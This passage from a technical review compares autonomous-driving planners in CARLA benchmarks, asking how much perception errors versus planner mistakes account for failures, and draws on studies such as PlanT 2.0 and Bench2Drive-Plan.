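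These gains are larger than those from giving PLUTO or VAD ground-truth inputs, even though perception with lidar and radar still makes many errors. The tests used different routes, but on Bench2Drive alone, lidar raised the student's success rate by six points.

Nguyen and colleagues also improved perception on real recordings. They trained a camera-only version of TransFuser v6 on NAVSIM and on scenes from CARLA, using only the perception labels from the CARLA scenes so that the network would not copy the simulated driving style. The network's PDM score rose from 85.4 to 86.4, and its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 28.3 to 31.4. The gains are small but consistent with better perception improving the driving.

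### Failures with the true scene

Planners make many mistakes even with ground-truth input. On Bench2Drive's emergency-braking routes, PLUTO, which uses ground-truth input, succeeded 28% of the time, while the sensor-based DriveAdapter succeeded 65% of the time. DriveAdapter had learned to reproduce an expert's internal features, which may have helped more than accurate object positions. On routes where a pedestrian steps out from beside parked vehicles, PLUTO's average score was exactly 50.0. A car gets that score if it completes every route but hits one pedestrian on each, so PLUTO probably failed to brake for pedestrians whose positions it had been given.

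*PlanT 2.0* examines such failures in detail. The planner was trained to imitate PDM-Lite, and it receives a simple map of the road and the true bounding boxes of vehicles, moving pedestrians, construction objects, traffic lights and stop signs. Its developers, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, changed one part of a scene at a time and recorded how the planned path responded.

When roadworks were moved from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if they were in its way. When the traffic cones were removed but the warning sign was left in the lane, the planner chose a path through the sign. CARLA's roadworks always look alike, so the planner had learned to react to the presence of cones and not to the space they occupy.

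Another test placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic in the next lane. The planner correctly waited while the car pointed straight ahead. With the car turned by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed rose abruptly, although the oncoming traffic was still there. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, so in every training example a turned car meant that it was safe to go.

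The expert's precision caused problems too. PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, which is safe because it has their exact positions and its own exact path. PlanT 2.0 learned to leave similarly narrow gaps without matching the expert's precision, and it sometimes scraped a vehicle as it returned to its lane. A camera-based student that learns such gaps also has errors in its estimates of obstacle positions.

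Ground-truth input can be incomplete. On certain rural roads, oncoming vehicles cross slightly into the car's lane and a fence limits the space on the other side. The planner's input did not include the fence, so the car repeatedly hit it. A camera-based system could at least have detected the fence.

### Short and long routes

PlanT 2.0 receives the true scene and TransFuser v6 uses sensors. They are roughly comparable because both learned from PDM-Lite or a modified version of it. The hardest test is CARLA's long official validation routes, which are all in Town13 and have about 100 hazards each. The normalised driving score used on these routes adjusts the infraction penalty for distance, so a car does not gain by stopping early.

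| Test | TransFuser v6 (sensors) | PlanT 2.0 (true scene) | PDM-Lite (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, 150 m routes | 95.2 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Longest6 v2, 1 to 2 km routes | 62 | 74.7 | 73 |
| Validation routes, town included in training | 14.65 | 28.6 | 58.50 |
| Validation routes, town new to the planner | 4.04 | 13.4 | 58.50 |

The sensor-based student did slightly better on the short routes but fell far behind on the long ones, partly because small differences build up. A planner that fails at 13% of hazards, as TransFuser v6 did on Bench2Drive, will make about 13 mistakes on a route with 100 hazards. At PDM-Lite's failure rate of 8%, it will make about 8.

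PDM-Lite follows rules and does not need training on the town. *PlanT 2.0* gives a slightly higher score for it, 61.55. By either figure, PlanT 2.0 scored less than half as much as PDM-Lite even with perfect perception, and its score fell by about half in a new town. Perception therefore cannot account for all of the 54-point gap between TransFuser v6 and PDM-Lite in an unfamiliar town.

The difference between TransFuser v6 and PlanT 2.0 is a better but still rough estimate of perception's effect, because the two planners have different networks and training data. TransFuser v6 learned from LEAD's more cautious driving, which probably helped it, so the comparison may understate the effect of its perception errors.

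*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested eight planners in CARLA under the version 2.1 scoring rules and also found that access to the true scene helps most on long routes. On four sets of whole routes, the planners given the true scene averaged 75.1 (PlanT 2.0), 74.4 (CaRL) and 72.0 (PDM-Lite), while TransFuser++, the best sensor-based planner, averaged 53.6. On separate short hazards, TransFuser++ scored 55.9, ahead of PDM-Lite (53.1), PlanT 2.0 (53.0) and CaRL (42.8).

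Most of the gap on whole routes between TransFuser++ and the planners given the true scene comes from one result. TransFuser++ scored 2.5 on Longest6 and completed only 4.6% of the distance, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured 70% route completion for it on Longest6 v2. This difference suggests a problem with the test setup. On the other three sets, TransFuser++ averages 70.6 and the planners given the true scene average between 74.7 and 76.6, so excluding Longest6 shrinks the gap from about 20 points to about 5.

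No planner did well at avoiding obstacles such as roadworks, parked vehicles and opening car doors. PDM-Lite had the highest average on these, at 35.9, followed by CaRL at 35.5 and TransFuser++ at 33.7. PDM-Lite's low score is surprising because it succeeds on 92.3% of Bench2Drive, which includes many of the same hazards, so results probably depend on the details of the test routes. Diffusion Planner averaged only 27.6 on the whole routes when given the true scene. Atasever and colleagues used the version trained on nuPlan and did not retrain it for CARLA.

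### When planner mistakes hide perception errors

The small gain from true inputs in *Bench2Drive-Plan* may reflect the weakness of its planners. Among the five planners given the true scene, PLUTO had the highest driving score, 64.74. Two sensor-based systems in the same comparison, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 85.07 and 86.77. PLUTO's success rate was 35.9%, about half the 72.7% that BevAD reached with learned perception.

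A version of PLUTO that also uses rules to choose among its paths scored 92.6 out of 100 on nuPlan's recorded everyday traffic, close to the 93.5 for replaying the human driver's path. Bench2Drive, by contrast, contains staged hazards that are rare in such recordings.

Perception errors can reduce a planner's success rate less if it already fails often for other reasons. If perception errors ruin one in ten routes that a planner would otherwise complete successfully, a planner with a success rate of 35.9% loses 3.6 percentage points, while one with PDM-Lite's 92.3% loses 9.2. The same errors therefore look much less important in tests on the weaker planner.

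VAD's results fit this explanation. Its original planner improved by 4.5 points when given the ground-truth scene, while three changes to its planning and training improved it by 12.1 points without ground-truth input. Once those changes remove some of the planner's own mistakes, perception errors may account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

Studies with stronger planners found that perception had a larger effect on driving. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 detectors with the original PlanT, which had matched its expert's driving on an earlier version of Longest6, and found that better detection was associated with better driving. TransFuser v6, whose success rate is more than twice PLUTO's, improved clearly with lidar and radar.
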